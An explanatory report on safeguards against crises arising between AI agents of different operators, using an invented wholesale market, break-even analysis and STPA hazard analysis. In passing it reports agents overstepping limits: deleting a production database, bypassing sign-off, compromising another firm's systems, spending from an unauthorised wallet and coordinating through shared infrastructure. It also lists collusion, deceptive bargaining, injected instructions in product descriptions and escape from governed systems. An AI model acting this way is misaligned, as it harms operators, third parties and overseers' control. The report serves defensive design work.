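# Designing Safeguards for Crises Between AI Agents Before Any Has Occurred

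## Crises between AI agents and the lack of incident records

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or sending requests, with little or no human approval of each one. Most current agents consist of a large language model and software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. An agent's operator is the organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Companies use agents for work on documents, code and customer queries. As their suppliers and customers do the same, agents of different operators increasingly deal with one another, sometimes with no person involved on either side.

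An interaction crisis is serious harm that arises from how several agents respond to one another, even if each works as its operator intended. It can take the form of a cascade, in which one failure or protective action causes the next. Suppose a parts supplier's stock database goes down for a minute, and the supplier's selling agent reports that everything has sold out. Buying agents at forty companies turn to a second supplier, whose agent has instructions to treat a sudden flood of orders as an attack, so it refuses all new customers. The buyers move on to a third, much smaller supplier and bid against one another for its stock. Within minutes the price has tripled and some factories cannot get parts at all. Only the database failed. Every agent followed its instructions, and the second supplier's protective refusal made matters worse.

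By contrast, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known failures of single agents from 2025. Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes. Amazon's Kiro agent, while working on a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed the required two-person sign-off, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The second failure harmed people who had never used the agent. But in both cases an investigator could trace the harm to one agent, and one organisation could change that agent's permissions.

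Safeguards for single agents follow the same logic. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour in real time, flags anomalies, and halts the agent or calls in a person. Such a monitor might well have caught Replit's agent. It would probably have flagged none of the forty buying agents in the parts example, since a buyer that changes supplier when the first has no stock is doing its job.

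*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, argues that controls have to cover the whole system of interacting agents. Some failures require more than one agent, and some occur even though no single agent is faulty. An ordinary error by one agent can also spread or grow as others respond to it. These problems are harder to contain than trouble among human staff because agents act so fast that a cascade can finish before anyone intervenes, and because operators often run many copies of one design, so a single flaw can appear in all of them at once.

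How far such effects will go is still partly conjecture. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, warn that groups of agents may behave harmfully in ways that nobody could predict from the individual agents, but they are explicitly writing about a large future network of agents. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes a hypothetical case in which an agent defending a computer network learns that striking back works better than passive defence, the attacking agent responds in kind, and the two escalate into cyberattacks with real-world consequences.

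### The records as of late 2026

Many accounts of misbehaving agents had been published by then. Wang and colleagues narrowed 3,754 records from two public repositories of AI incidents to 695 in which an agent had failed someone using or encountering it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. In 184 of them, a real party suffered actual consequences. Nearly all the others are vulnerabilities or demonstrations that researchers disclosed before anyone was harmed.

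AI developers and the people who test their models have added more records. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on its disclosure page by mid-October. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of far more incidents at OpenAI and other developers, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

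The published accounts of these collections contain no documented cases of serious harm arising between agents of different operators. Kumar and colleagues have one code for faults that spread across agents and another for tampering with messages between agents, but either code can apply when all the agents belong to one operator. Their paper describes no harm between agents of different operators. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes an entry titled *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges* (2026), which is based on research findings rather than a harmful event.

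Some cases come close to a crisis between AI agents. The AI Incident Database, one of the repositories that Wang and colleagues used, lists OpenAI models that reportedly compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The harm crossed a company boundary, but the models harmed the other company's computers, not its agents. The nearest case of many agents responding to one another is an OpenAI cyber exercise with about 1,200 agents, which the Japanese news site TECH+ describes in *約1,200のAIエージェントはなぜ「集団暴走」したのか OpenAIの事故で何が起きた？* (2026). The agents should have worked in isolation, but they turned shared infrastructure into a message board and divided up the work among themselves. However, they all had the same operator.

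A count of zero is weak evidence that nothing has happened. Wang and colleagues compared 36 entries with "agent" in the title across their two repositories and found only six incidents in both, so each repository evidently misses many incidents. Their study also included only failures that arose between an agent and a person, which would exclude some interaction crises. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. A small interaction crisis may well have already been recorded as a price spike or an outage because nobody looked at both sides of the exchange.

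Laboratory work fills part of the gap. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) draws on 2,500 recorded runs in which agents served different parties, in settings from cooperative legal work to contract negotiation, and sorts the failures into 20 kinds. Its finding that a team's overall score can hide the failure of one agent bears directly on record-keeping. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) ran a simulated town of agents 79 times and saw large differences between runs with identical rules. Their town had one underlying model and one dominant troublemaker, so the result may not carry over to commerce. If it does, even a thoroughly documented crisis would be a poor guide to the next one. Such experiments can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in real trade.

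### Why the records are missing

The simplest reason for the lack of incident records is that there has been little to record. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that by mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Businesses mostly used agents internally, where a person or a program could check the output, or gave them narrow customer-facing jobs with strict limits. Where a system did contain several agents, often only one was active at a time. However, agents also come into contact without companies planning it. Reid and colleagues note that consumers' personal agents have begun to turn up as "users" of company services, and *Agents of Chaos* reports that Moltbook, a social platform only for AI agents, drew 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. Even so, that paper finds "limited empirical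 grounding" on which failures emerge when agents run continuously among people and other agents.

Severe events are also rare, so a short record may contain none even if the system is dangerous. If a kind of crisis happens once every ten years on average, at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in the first year is e^(-0.1), or about 90 per cent. The chance of seeing none in the first three years is about 74 per cent. A clean record over so short a time is therefore only weak evidence that a system is safe.

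Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out the sensitive material that would explain an agent's behaviour, such as its written reasoning or browser history. Only two of METR's 44 incidents were shared privately by companies, both anonymously. A crisis between operators would be even harder to reconstruct, because the buyer's and seller's operators would each hold one half of the exchange and have commercial and legal reasons to keep it private.

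Incident reporting is still largely voluntary. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's admission that it and the wider AI community "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", meaning behaviour that a model's developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. In September 2026 OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that METR has asked companies to track incidents systematically and to let outside experts with access to the models involved lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

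Finally, agents change faster than data about them can accumulate. On 26 June 2026 an OpenAI model under test paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September. By the time Forlini reported it in October, the company had a new flagship model and had cut off live internet access during training and evaluation, so the record describes an earlier model and a set-up that had since changed. The set-up matters as much as the model. Wang and colleagues argue that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does between human checks, and they found that incident reports rarely give details such as approval requirements consistently.

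The single-agent records are still useful to a designer, mainly as a source of mechanisms to test, but they cannot supply numbers. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry yields no failure rates because it has no count of deployed agents to divide by. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources contain nothing on whether a safeguard worked. The registry therefore cannot show at what volume of orders a market should slow down. To set such a threshold, a designer has to begin with hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways in which a system could cause harm.

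### Five kinds of safeguard

A default action is what an agent does when it has no reliable instruction, information or partner. A buying agent that loses its price feed might stop ordering, keep ordering at the last known price, or order only essentials.

A fallback protocol is a simpler way of interacting that agents agree on beforehand and switch to when their normal interaction fails. For example, two agents whose negotiation keeps repeating itself might stop sending free-form messages and instead exchange fixed offers that each can only accept or refuse.

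A rate limit caps how many actions an agent or group of agents may take in a given time. It is meant to slow the build-up of harm, whatever the cause, until someone can find out what is happening.

A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows activity when a measured quantity, such as a price or the number of orders, crosses a set level. Its designers have to choose the quantity, the level and the conditions for resuming activity.

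Escalation passes a decision from an agent to a person. The person may know things the agent does not, but works more slowly and can handle only a limited number of cases.

### An example market

An invented online wholesale market with 500 buying agents from many operators serves as an example for applying these safeguards. Each agent normally places 2 orders a minute at $200 an order, so the market handles 1,000 orders, or $200,000, a minute. Ten human reviewers handle the cases that agents pass to them. Each case takes one reviewer two minutes, so together they can settle five cases a minute, or one for every 200 orders.

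Now suppose that stock of some product looks low, and every agent doubles its orders to be safe. An operator with a single agent in the market sees it spend an extra $400 a minute, which could look like normal busy trading. Across the whole market, the agents place another 1,000 orders and spend another $200,000 every minute, while the reviewers can still settle only five cases in that time.

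## Deciding whether to build a safeguard before there is evidence

Suppose the company that runs the wholesale market is considering a rate limit that would slow the agents whenever total orders doubled. The limit would cost money every year and occasionally delay legitimate orders. It would help only if the agents one day started panic buying, and nobody has a record from which to estimate how likely that is. Two American social scientists, writing mainly about nuclear power and other industrial hazards, gave the best-known reasons for doubting such precautions.

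### The case for waiting

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two ways of dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, usually under central control. Resilience means coping with unforeseen dangers after they appear and learning from them. Banning a drug that might prove harmful is an example of anticipation, while a drug industry inventive enough to produce medicines for new diseases is a source of resilience.

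Wildavsky usually preferred resilience because dangers are hard to predict. Most dangers a planner can imagine will never happen, and the one that does may not be on the planner's list. Guarding against every imagined danger uses up money, staff and attention that could go towards coping with the real one. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, he argued that anticipation is the better choice only if people know what will go wrong, when, how to prevent it and how much prevention is enough, and then act on that knowledge. Someone designing safeguards for crises between AI agents knows very little of this. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review essay that covers the book, Short (1990) notes that Wildavsky leaned towards resilience even where people could predict a danger well but did not know what to do about it.

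Precautions can also prevent learning. Wildavsky used the phrase "trial without error" for a policy of allowing nothing until someone has shown it to be harmless. He thought that small failures reveal where a system is weak and give people practice in recovering, and that a system stays stable only if its parts can take risks and sometimes fail. In the wholesale market, an operator whose agent overbuys on a rumour might lose a few thousand dollars and rewrite the agent's instructions. If several hundred operators did this, each in its own way, the market might become less prone to panic than any central limit could make it. With the limit in place, they might never find out that their instructions were bad.

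Wildavsky still held this view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* that April, he wrote that the breakdown did not refute it, since accidents only show that risk is part of life.

### Safety devices that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a different lesson from the same plant in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999). He argued that two properties make some systems prone to accidents nobody can foresee. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or expects. The other is tight coupling, where events follow one another quickly, with little slack and no way to pause. When a system has both, several small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands what is happening.

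A safety device is another part of the system, with its own connections and ways to fail. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that engineers were adding duplicate components to prevent a single cause from disabling everything, but that the added complexity was causing such failures. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe an accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant flow, and part of the core melted.

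Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), collected less dramatic examples. At Three Mile Island, security checks against intruders delayed experts the plant urgently needed. An inspector complained to them that the number of snubbers, devices that steady pipes in an earthquake, had grown from four to four or five thousand. The snubbers got in the way of inspections and made the piping so rigid that everyday use put more stress on it. Nichols and Wildavsky also considered a proposal to make every reactor shut itself down at the first sign of trouble. Each emergency shutdown rapidly changes a reactor's temperature and pressure, so a very sensitive trigger would wear out the equipment it was meant to protect.

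Something similar could happen in a market of agents. In the parts example, the second supplier's defence against attack drove its would-be customers to a much smaller firm. A halt across the wholesale market could likewise send 500 agents looking for the same goods elsewhere.

### What trial and error requires

People can learn from an error only if they survive it. If a $6 million loss were spread evenly over the market's 500 operators, each would lose $12,000, which would hurt but probably teach them something. The same loss could put a single small supplier out of business. Wildavsky himself accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Short adds that the people harmed by an error are often not those who chose to run the risk, and that companies' short-term interests have seldom favoured the kind of trial and error that improves safety.

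People may fail to learn even from an error that does no damage. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes a near miss in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A valve failed, coolant escaped, and control-room staff misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity and was not damaged. An engineer from the manufacturer investigated, and he and his colleagues pressed for a warning to every plant with the same equipment, but their memo stalled in the company's customer service division. Eighteen months later, staff at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling in the same way and made a serious accident worse. The manufacturer failed to pass on the lesson even though it had all the information itself. In an agent market, competitors would have to share such lessons with each other.

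Perrow's account of tight coupling also gives a reason to prepare. People can often improvise a recovery when events move slowly, but Perrow argues that when events move fast, designers have to put buffers and substitutes in place beforehand, because there will be little chance to find them during the emergency. In the wholesale market, staff could improvise very little before a great deal of money was lost.

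Dulac and colleagues accept much of what Perrow wrote about duplicate components but object that he considered no other engineering remedy. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control loosens coupling by keeping aircraft well apart and limiting how sectors of airspace interact, so that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues also point out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking.

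A spending cap, like a lifeboat, is useful whatever caused the emergency. It limits the money lost in a buying panic whether the panic began with a rumour, a broken database or an attack. By Wildavsky's definition it arguably counts as resilience, since it helps people cope with a danger they did not foresee. Setting the cap still requires some prediction, because a cap that is too low will obstruct ordinary trade and one that is too high will fail to prevent most of the damage. But his objection applies much more strongly to a safeguard tailored to one imagined chain of events than to a simple cap.

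### The break-even rule

A designer who wants to compare the costs and benefits of a safeguard can use a short formula. Build it if

p × L × r > C + F

where p is the chance of the crisis in any one year, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss the safeguard would avert, C is the yearly cost of the safeguard, and F is the yearly cost of false trips, the occasions when it acts although there is no crisis. The left side is the loss that the safeguard averts in an average year.

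For the proposed rate limit, suppose L is $6 million, half an hour of the extra spending in the example, r is 0.7, C is $40,000 and F is $44,000. The limit would save $4.2 million if the crisis came, and it costs $84,000 a year whether or not it does. Dividing $84,000 by $4.2 million gives 0.02, so the limit is worth building if the yearly chance of the crisis is above 2 per cent, or one crisis in fifty years on average.

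US regulators know this method as break-even or threshold analysis. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) quotes the federal budget office's instruction to use it when officials cannot put a money value on important benefits or costs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for using it to decide on rules whose benefits nobody can quantify. Homeland security analysts face the same problem with terrorist attacks. They calculate the lowest probability of attack at which a measure would pay for itself and leave decision-makers to judge whether the real probability is higher, as IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* explains.

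That judgement is easier than estimating p itself. If people who know the market put the yearly chance anywhere between 5 and 20 per cent, they can build the limit without agreeing on a figure. If their estimates all fall below 0.5 per cent, they can leave it. The decision is harder when the range includes the break-even point, as 0.5 to 10 per cent does. A cheaper design may settle the matter, since halving the yearly cost lowers the break-even chance to 1 per cent. Otherwise, someone has to choose between the estimates. The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) quotes a US court that expected an agency with competing estimates to "hazard a guess as to which is correct".

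A clean record is little help with the guess, since it would take about 150 crisis-free years to rule out a yearly chance of 2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. It is better to split p into steps that people can observe or test. Suppose false reports of a shortage occur twice a year, most agents respond by doubling their orders 5 per cent of the time, and nobody steps in for half an hour in 30 per cent of those cases. Multiplying these gives 0.03 crises a year, or a yearly chance of roughly 3 per cent. Each number is open to dispute, but the market's staff can count false reports and run the agents in a simulation to see how many double their orders.

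### Where the rule fails

The result depends on other guesses besides p. The table gives the break-even chance when one assumption in the example changes.

| Change to the example | Break-even yearly chance |
|--|--|
| None | 2.0% |
| The limit averts 35% of the loss instead of 70% | 4.0% |
| False trips cost twice as much | 3.0% |
| The limit itself causes a $6 million crisis once in 200 years | 2.7% |
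| Another safeguard already averts 70% of the loss | 6.7% |
| The crisis would cost $60 million | 0.2% |

For a safeguard that has never operated, r is about as uncertain as p. The fourth row includes Perrow's objection as an extra cost of $30,000 a year. The fifth row shows why safeguards should not be judged one at a time. Two rate limits could each pass the test alone, but once the first is in place, the second can prevent only part of the remaining loss, so a crisis would have to be much more likely to justify adding it.

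The last row shows a more serious weakness. Anyone who imagines a large enough loss can justify almost any safeguard, however unlikely the crisis. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains that the standard techniques work when analysts can estimate probabilities with reasonable confidence, but that decision science has no agreed method for catastrophes where they cannot. Averages can also undervalue a safeguard. A firm that can afford $84,000 every year may not survive losing $6 million once, so it may sensibly pay for protection even when p is below break-even, as people do when they buy insurance. When nobody could recover from a loss, it makes more sense to decide what the market must never be able to do, and then find the cheapest way to prevent it.

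The rule also treats the market as a single payer. An operator that bears a $12,000 share of the loss would save only $8,400 from the rate limit even if the crisis were certain, so it would never pay $84,000 a year for the limit by itself, although the operators together might gain from it.

### What can wait and what cannot

The formula compares building a safeguard with never building it, but a designer can also wait. Economists analyze such choices as "real options". Waiting is valuable when better information is coming, but it can be especially damaging when the harm would be irreversible (Center for Growth and Opportunity, comment to the US budget office, 2023).

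The difficulty and expense of adding the safeguard later also matter. Perrow recounts that in 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission decided that existing nuclear plants, and those it would license over the next four years, did not need a backup system for emergency shutdown because fitting one would cost too much. Nichols and Wildavsky found that adding earthquake supports to older plants, which had little room for them, slowed maintenance and so exposed workers to more radiation. Germany also faced retrofitting costs when it had to alter large numbers of solar installations already feeding its power grid.

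In the wholesale market, the rules for messages between agents would be hard to change later. Suppose the organisers could add a field to every message that identifies the agent's operator and gives a way to reach a person there. Adding it while they are still writing the message format would cost $10,000, but once 500 agents use the format, changing them would cost $2,000 each, or $1 million in all. Even if the field had no use in the meantime, adding it now would be worthwhile if the chance of needing it later were above 1 per cent. By contrast, staff can change the order volume that triggers a rate limit in an afternoon, because it is a number in the market's own software. They can start with a rough value and correct it as they collect data on normal trade.

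Like the message format, the power to stop an agent from outside should be built early. Tomašev and colleagues want authorised overseers to be able to stop an agent together with any work it has passed on to other agents. This requires a record of which agent gave each task to which, and operators can arrange that much more easily before their agents start trading. Such provisions add complexity, so Perrow's warning is a reason to keep them few and simple.

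### The disagreement in late 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad range of defences and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want society to rely only on making models safe or restricting who has them. Like Wildavsky, they count what people lose by holding a technology back, and they cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example. But they do not treat resilience as a reason to put off preparing, and their new research organisation, STABL, plans to work out ways of strengthening resilience.

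Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change, even as its capabilities improve quickly. If that holds for trade between agents, designers will have time to learn from small failures. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that if common standards make agents very easy to connect, the number and complexity of their dealings could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards, so they want work to begin before large networks exist. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, think that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is already outpacing the ability to guard against its risks.

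The evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed, since businesses have been slow to connect their agents to one another but Moltbook grew very fast. A designer who cannot tell which pace to expect has good reason to build early the few provisions that would be hard to add later. For the rest, a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues is partly in line with Wildavsky. They suggest trying out several market designs, starting with narrow uses that people can control, where an error would do little harm.

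## Finding the crises to design for without incident records

Designers have to identify possible crises before they can estimate how likely each one is. In older industries, they can find many of them in accident reports. Designers of safeguards for AI agents have no such reports, so they have to draw on near misses, failures in similar systems and an analysis of how the parts of their own system fit together. Even a careful list will miss some crises, so they also need safeguards that limit harm whatever its cause.

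### Near misses and similar systems

A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but did not. In the wholesale market, it might be a burst of duplicate orders that a supplier noticed and cancelled, or a jump in orders that subsided within a minute. The company that runs the market can find such events in its logs long before it has a crisis to study. It also knows how many orders went through without trouble, so it can calculate how often near misses happen, which it could not do from the public incident registries.

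Near misses on other platforms mainly show designers what to look for. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment of Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for other agents to follow. Many may have failed, but a designer can still ask where a seller in the wholesale market might hide an instruction, and the product description is an obvious place.

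Systems without AI agents can be just as instructive. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Ferries in the area carry cars with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars on board, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks could remove them. The cars had worked as designed, like the second supplier's defence in the parts example.

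Reid and colleagues also cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36 per cent, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Like the petrol sellers, selling agents in the wholesale market can see one another's prices and respond automatically, so high prices without any agreement belong on the list. A designer cannot borrow the 36 per cent figure, however, because it reflects the fuel trade, local competition and programs that were not language models.

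### Analysing how the system fits together

Near misses and comparisons produce a patchy list, because they depend on what has happened and who wrote it down. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a more systematic method. Traditional methods divide a system into components, estimate how often each one fails, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas explain that this works only if the components operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and have no feedback loops. Buying agents that respond to one another's orders meet none of these conditions. An analyst using STPA instead looks for ways the instructions and information passing between parts could lead to harm, even if every part works as specified.

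The analysis starts with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system consider unacceptable. For the wholesale market, suppose the losses are that operators pay for goods they do not need, factories stop for lack of parts, and a supplier goes out of business.

Next come hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that might carry radioactive material to a city, but they can control the release of that material, so the release is the hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than seven to ten hazards and leaving individual components out of them, since naming a cause this early makes other causes easy to overlook. Three will do for the market:

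- H1: Buyers have committed to more goods than they need or can pay for.
- H2: Suppliers receive more orders than their systems can process.
- H3: Buyers with an urgent need cannot place an order.

A designer can restate a hazard as a constraint, such as "buyers must not commit to more goods than they need or can pay for". If buyers overcommit anyway, a second constraint requires the market to detect it and limit the loss. Neither constraint specifies a mechanism, so the designer can still compare solutions.

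The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who can direct whom and what information comes back. An operator gives its buying agent a budget and a shopping list, and receives spending reports. The agent sends orders to a supplier's selling agent and receives confirmations. The market company can suspend agents and sees the total flow of orders. A buyer has no real authority over a supplier, but Leveson and Thomas note that mistakes about who controls whom rarely affect the results much.

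Drawing the diagram can be enough to expose a gap in what the parties know. The market company sees total demand but does not know what any buyer needs, and each operator sees only its own agent and knows only its own needs. Nobody can tell whether a surge in orders is a panic or a real increase in demand.

### Resending an unanswered order

In the central step of STPA, analysts go through each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four kinds of unsafe control action: failing to take an action, taking it, taking it at the wrong time, and, for actions that last, stopping too soon or continuing too long. Analysts must also state the circumstances that make each action unsafe, because engineers would never design a system with an action that was always unsafe. The table applies the four kinds to resending an order after receiving no answer, which buying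 agents would do every day.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Hazard |
|--|--|--|
| Not taken | The order never reached the supplier and a factory is about to run out of the part, but the agent does not resend | H3 |
| Taken | The supplier accepted the order and only the confirmation went missing, but the agent resends | H1 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent resends after ten seconds when a busy supplier needs thirty to confirm, or after it has already bought the part elsewhere | H1, H2 |
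| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent gives up after one try during a brief outage, or keeps resending to an overloaded supplier | H3, H2 |

Each entry becomes a constraint on the agent. For example, the case of the missing confirmation gives the rule that resending an order must never cause a second purchase.

The last step is to work backwards from each unsafe action to causal scenarios, which explain how it could come about. Leveson and Thomas warn that a common flaw in control software is to assume that an earlier command worked. A buying agent with that flaw would never resend an order, so a factory might go without its part. An agent that always resends makes the opposite assumption, that silence means the order failed. But the order or the confirmation may have gone missing, the supplier's system may be slow, or an attacker may be blocking messages, and the agent can't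 tell which from silence alone.

Other scenarios involve timing. An engineer may have chosen the ten-second wait when the market was small, and confirmations may take longer as trade grows. Messages can also arrive out of order, so that a cancellation reaches the supplier before the order it should cancel.

The worst scenario involves all the agents at once. Suppose they use the same software, which resends an unanswered order every ten seconds, and confirmations stop for one minute. In that minute, the agents place their usual 1,000 orders and resend each one an average of 2.5 times, so suppliers receive 3,500 messages. In the last ten seconds, messages arrive at six times the normal rate, which may prevent an overloaded system from recovering. If suppliers treat every message as a new order, buyers spend $700,000 instead of $200,000. The average operator sees its agent spend an extra $1,000.

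These scenarios suggest specific remedies. If each order has a unique number that stays the same when the agent resends it, the supplier's system can recognise and discard duplicates. If an agent can check an order's status, it does not have to guess it. Longer, random waits prevent 500 agents from resending at the same time.

### STPA applied to AI systems

Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose using STPA to find hazards in an AI agent's workflow, such as leaking sensitive data or overwriting important records. They turn the resulting requirements into rules that software can enforce about where data may go and the order in which an agent may use its tools. One aim is to rely less on users to confirm each action. In the market, "check the order's status before resending it" is a rule of this type that a program outside the language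 model could enforce.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. One constraint is that safeguards must match the capabilities of the model in use. If the model becomes too capable for them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A market company could easily miss such a mismatch, because an operator might replace its agent's model overnight while the market's limits were still based on the old model's behaviour.

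STPA takes a lot of work, so designers will be tempted to have a language model do some of it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards it identifies include unlogged calls to the language model and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors. An analysis produced with AI help therefore needs its own checks.

These papers deal with an agent's workflow, a deployed model and an analysis tool. None of these is split between competing operators who each control one part, which is what makes the wholesale market difficult. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) doesn't use STPA but comes closer to that problem. It works from imagined scenarios and offers a graphical language with two types of diagram, one for the agents in a system and one for the steps of a process among them. The second type would suit the storm of resent orders. The paper's many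 examples show the variety of possible crises but not how likely any of them are.

There is little evidence that STPA works better than simpler methods for AI. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios the others did and many more, at lower cost. But they advocate the method, and those comparisons did not involve today's AI agents. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies STPA to a very simple control system that includes AI. It does not compare STPA with other methods, and it acknowledges that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether Leveson's model of accidents, on which STPA is based, is useful for AI at all. It also warns that the more detailed such an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing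 it for proof that a system is safe.

### Turning a known failure into a design requirement

A designer can also start from failures that others have described. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework describes the main ways a collection can fail when one organisation runs all the agents or several organisations share a set of rules. The table gives an example of each from the wholesale market.

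| Failure | Example in the wholesale market |
|--|--|
| Miscommunication | A buying agent orders 100 "units", meaning bolts, and the selling agent ships 100 boxes |
| Cascading errors | One agent passes on a wrong stock figure and others act on it |
| False consensus | Agents that check a price agree on the same wrong figure because they share a model or defer to one another |
| Drift in shared understanding | Agents come to mark every order as urgent, so the label loses its meaning |
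| Leaks of private information | A selling agent reveals one buyer's prices to another |
| Cascading infection | A hidden instruction in a product description spreads from agent to agent |
| Deceptive bargaining | An agent invents a rival offer to get a lower price |
| Depletion of a shared resource | Agents use up a shared data service's daily allowance by noon |
| Collusion | Selling agents find that undercutting does not pay, and all keep their prices high |
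| Escape from the governed system | A seller persuades a buying agent to trade through an outside link |
| Destabilising dynamics | Buyers all switch to the cheapest supplier, its price rises, and they all switch again |

Reid and colleagues chose these failures selectively, and the evidence behind them varies. The evidence for collusion includes the petrol prices, which come from a real market. The evidence for depletion comes partly from GovSim, in which Piatti and colleagues had language models share simulated fisheries and pastures. In most rounds the models soon exhausted the resource, although a sustainable strategy was available. For escape from the governed system, Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration in which security researchers at Zenity Labs got an agent to open a new chat channel to an attacker.

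An entry on the list needs a precise rule, someone who can enforce it and a test before it can become a design requirement. In the parts example, the error that cascaded was a false report that everything had sold out, and the best place to stop it is probably at its source. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak in which a chain of agents planned, carried out and criticised a task. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

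The rule could be that a selling agent may report an item as sold out only if its stock database has confirmed this within the past 60 seconds. Otherwise it must report the stock as unknown. Reid and colleagues give the shared infrastructure the job of enforcing common message formats, so the market company would add "unknown" to the permitted answers and reject any "sold out" message without a recent confirmation time. To test the rule, its staff could disconnect a supplier's database in a simulation and check that no "sold out" message gets through. The rule does not help if the database is working but wrong, and it does not specify what a buying agent should do when the answer is "unknown".

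### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion target

Aircraft designers also have to guard against accidents their aircraft have never had. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, sorts failure conditions by severity and sets lower probability limits for the more severe ones.

| Class | Typical effect | Tolerable average probability per flight hour |
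|--|--|--|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

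According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one accident in a billion hours.

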